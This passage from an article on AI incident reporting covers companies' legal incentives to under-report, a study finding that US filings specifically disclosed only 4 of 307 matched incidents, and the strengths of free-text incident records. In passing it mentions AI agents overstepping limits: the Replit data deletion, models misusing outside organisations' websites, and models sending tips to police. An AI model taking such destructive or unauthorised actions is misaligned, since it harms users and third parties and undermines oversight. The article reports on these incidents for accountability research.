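Recent cases have given companies more reason for the fear of lawsuits that McGregor describes. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, a verdict that could affect about 2,000 other pending lawsuits. Character.AI has settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability claims.

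More detailed categories could make this problem worse. An engineer might willingly file a bug report saying that a chatbot agrees with users too often, but hesitate to tick a box marked "contributed to self-harm", because a plaintiff's lawyer could show it to a jury. Hoefer makes the related point that candid incident reports reveal what engineers knew and when, which is useful both for preventing accidents and for suing the company.

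McGregor suggests that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements. This could make a company's products safer while creating less evidence for lawsuits. But other companies and the public would not see the incidents, so others could repeat the same mistakes.

He bases his explanation on years of running the AI Incident Database and advising organisations, but he has not measured how many incidents companies suppress. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, also found that AI developers and users report too little. This does not establish that fear of lawsuits is the cause. Legal risk does not always keep companies quiet, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published embarrassing accounts of their agents' behaviour.

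### Four incidents out of 307

Company filings offer another way to test whether categories are the problem. US public companies describe their risks and legal disputes to investors largely in prose, so they can mention an AI failure that fits no existing category.

They rarely do. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started with 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to 2026 and could match 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the US. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident.

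| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Identified the incident | 4 |
| Mentioned a related legal consequence only | 3 |
| Discussed the same general type of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The 278 general discussions were often only loosely relevant. In 84 of them, the filing covered both the technology and the kind of harm involved, while the rest covered just one. For instance, a car company could warn investors about accidents in general without mentioning that one of its self-driving cars had hit someone. The researchers also did not check whether a warning had appeared before the incident, so some of these passages may have had nothing to do with it.

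To check their search, the researchers chose 40 incidents with no specific disclosure and read all the relevant filings in full. They found nothing they had missed. Their result also changed little when the search covered six months or two years instead of one year.

Companies have to tell investors about events that a reasonable investor would consider important, and most AI incidents are too small to affect the finances of a company like Alphabet, so the low number does not mean that companies broke the law. The incidents that did appear tended to involve large losses or formal legal action. Zillow reported a loss of about $304 million, and General Motors reported a cost of about $478 million connected with Cruise, its self-driving car company.

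Company size may also matter. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Microsoft and Amazon accounted for 254 of the incidents, and the study's figures imply that they made specific or legal disclosures about only three. The other 16 companies made such disclosures about four of their 53. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they fit the idea that companies are more likely to report a failure in a filing when it could noticeably affect their profits.

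US companies' current report form has an item for material cybersecurity incidents, but during the study it had none for AI incidents. A dedicated item might prompt more companies to disclose AI incidents. It would still cover only those that matter to investors, which would leave out many harms to ordinary people.

The study did not include press releases, company blogs or investor calls, so some companies may have discussed their incidents there. It also left out private companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were responsible for most of the agent cases above. And because it began with incidents that were already public, it cannot show how many incidents companies have not disclosed.

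### What free text preserved

The AI Incident Database recorded the Belgian suicide before MIT had a label for overreliance, and the Replit deletion before the federal term "control incident" existed. Editors could describe both in ordinary sentences. These records are evidence that missing categories did not regularly hide new kinds of failure. If they had, databases should contain few examples from before the categories existed.

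Researchers can also search those sentences for something that no category covers. Mengesha and colleagues wrote a program that gives a language model a precise question and a set of incident records. The model sorts the records into full matches, partial matches and the rest. They found examples involving chatbots and self-harm this way, without needing a category for them in the database.

The results depend heavily on the question. If a researcher asks about teenagers who killed themselves with a chatbot's help, an adult's death is only a partial match, and so is the case of a teenager who survived an attempt. Two researchers who differ on whether to widen the question to include such cases will get different counts from the same records.

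Changing vocabulary also makes keyword searches harder to interpret. Writers have called sexual images made with AI "fake porn", "deepfake nudes" and "non-consensual intimate imagery". Someone who searches for only one of these phrases could mistake a change in language for a change in the number of cases.

Companies sometimes deliberately leave facts out of their reports. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations whose websites the company's models misused, partly because those organisations asked it not to. Omitting the names may protect the organisations from attackers, but an editor who reads two such reports cannot always tell whether they describe the same website.

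Free text is also of little use to someone who does not know what to look for. Before 2026, for example, few people would have thought to ask how often AI models send tips to the police. A rising count in a labelled category can alert people to a problem they had not suspected. The people who run a database could partly make up for a missing category by reading a random sample of new records every few months, without looking for anything in particular, and noting whatever seems unfamiliar.
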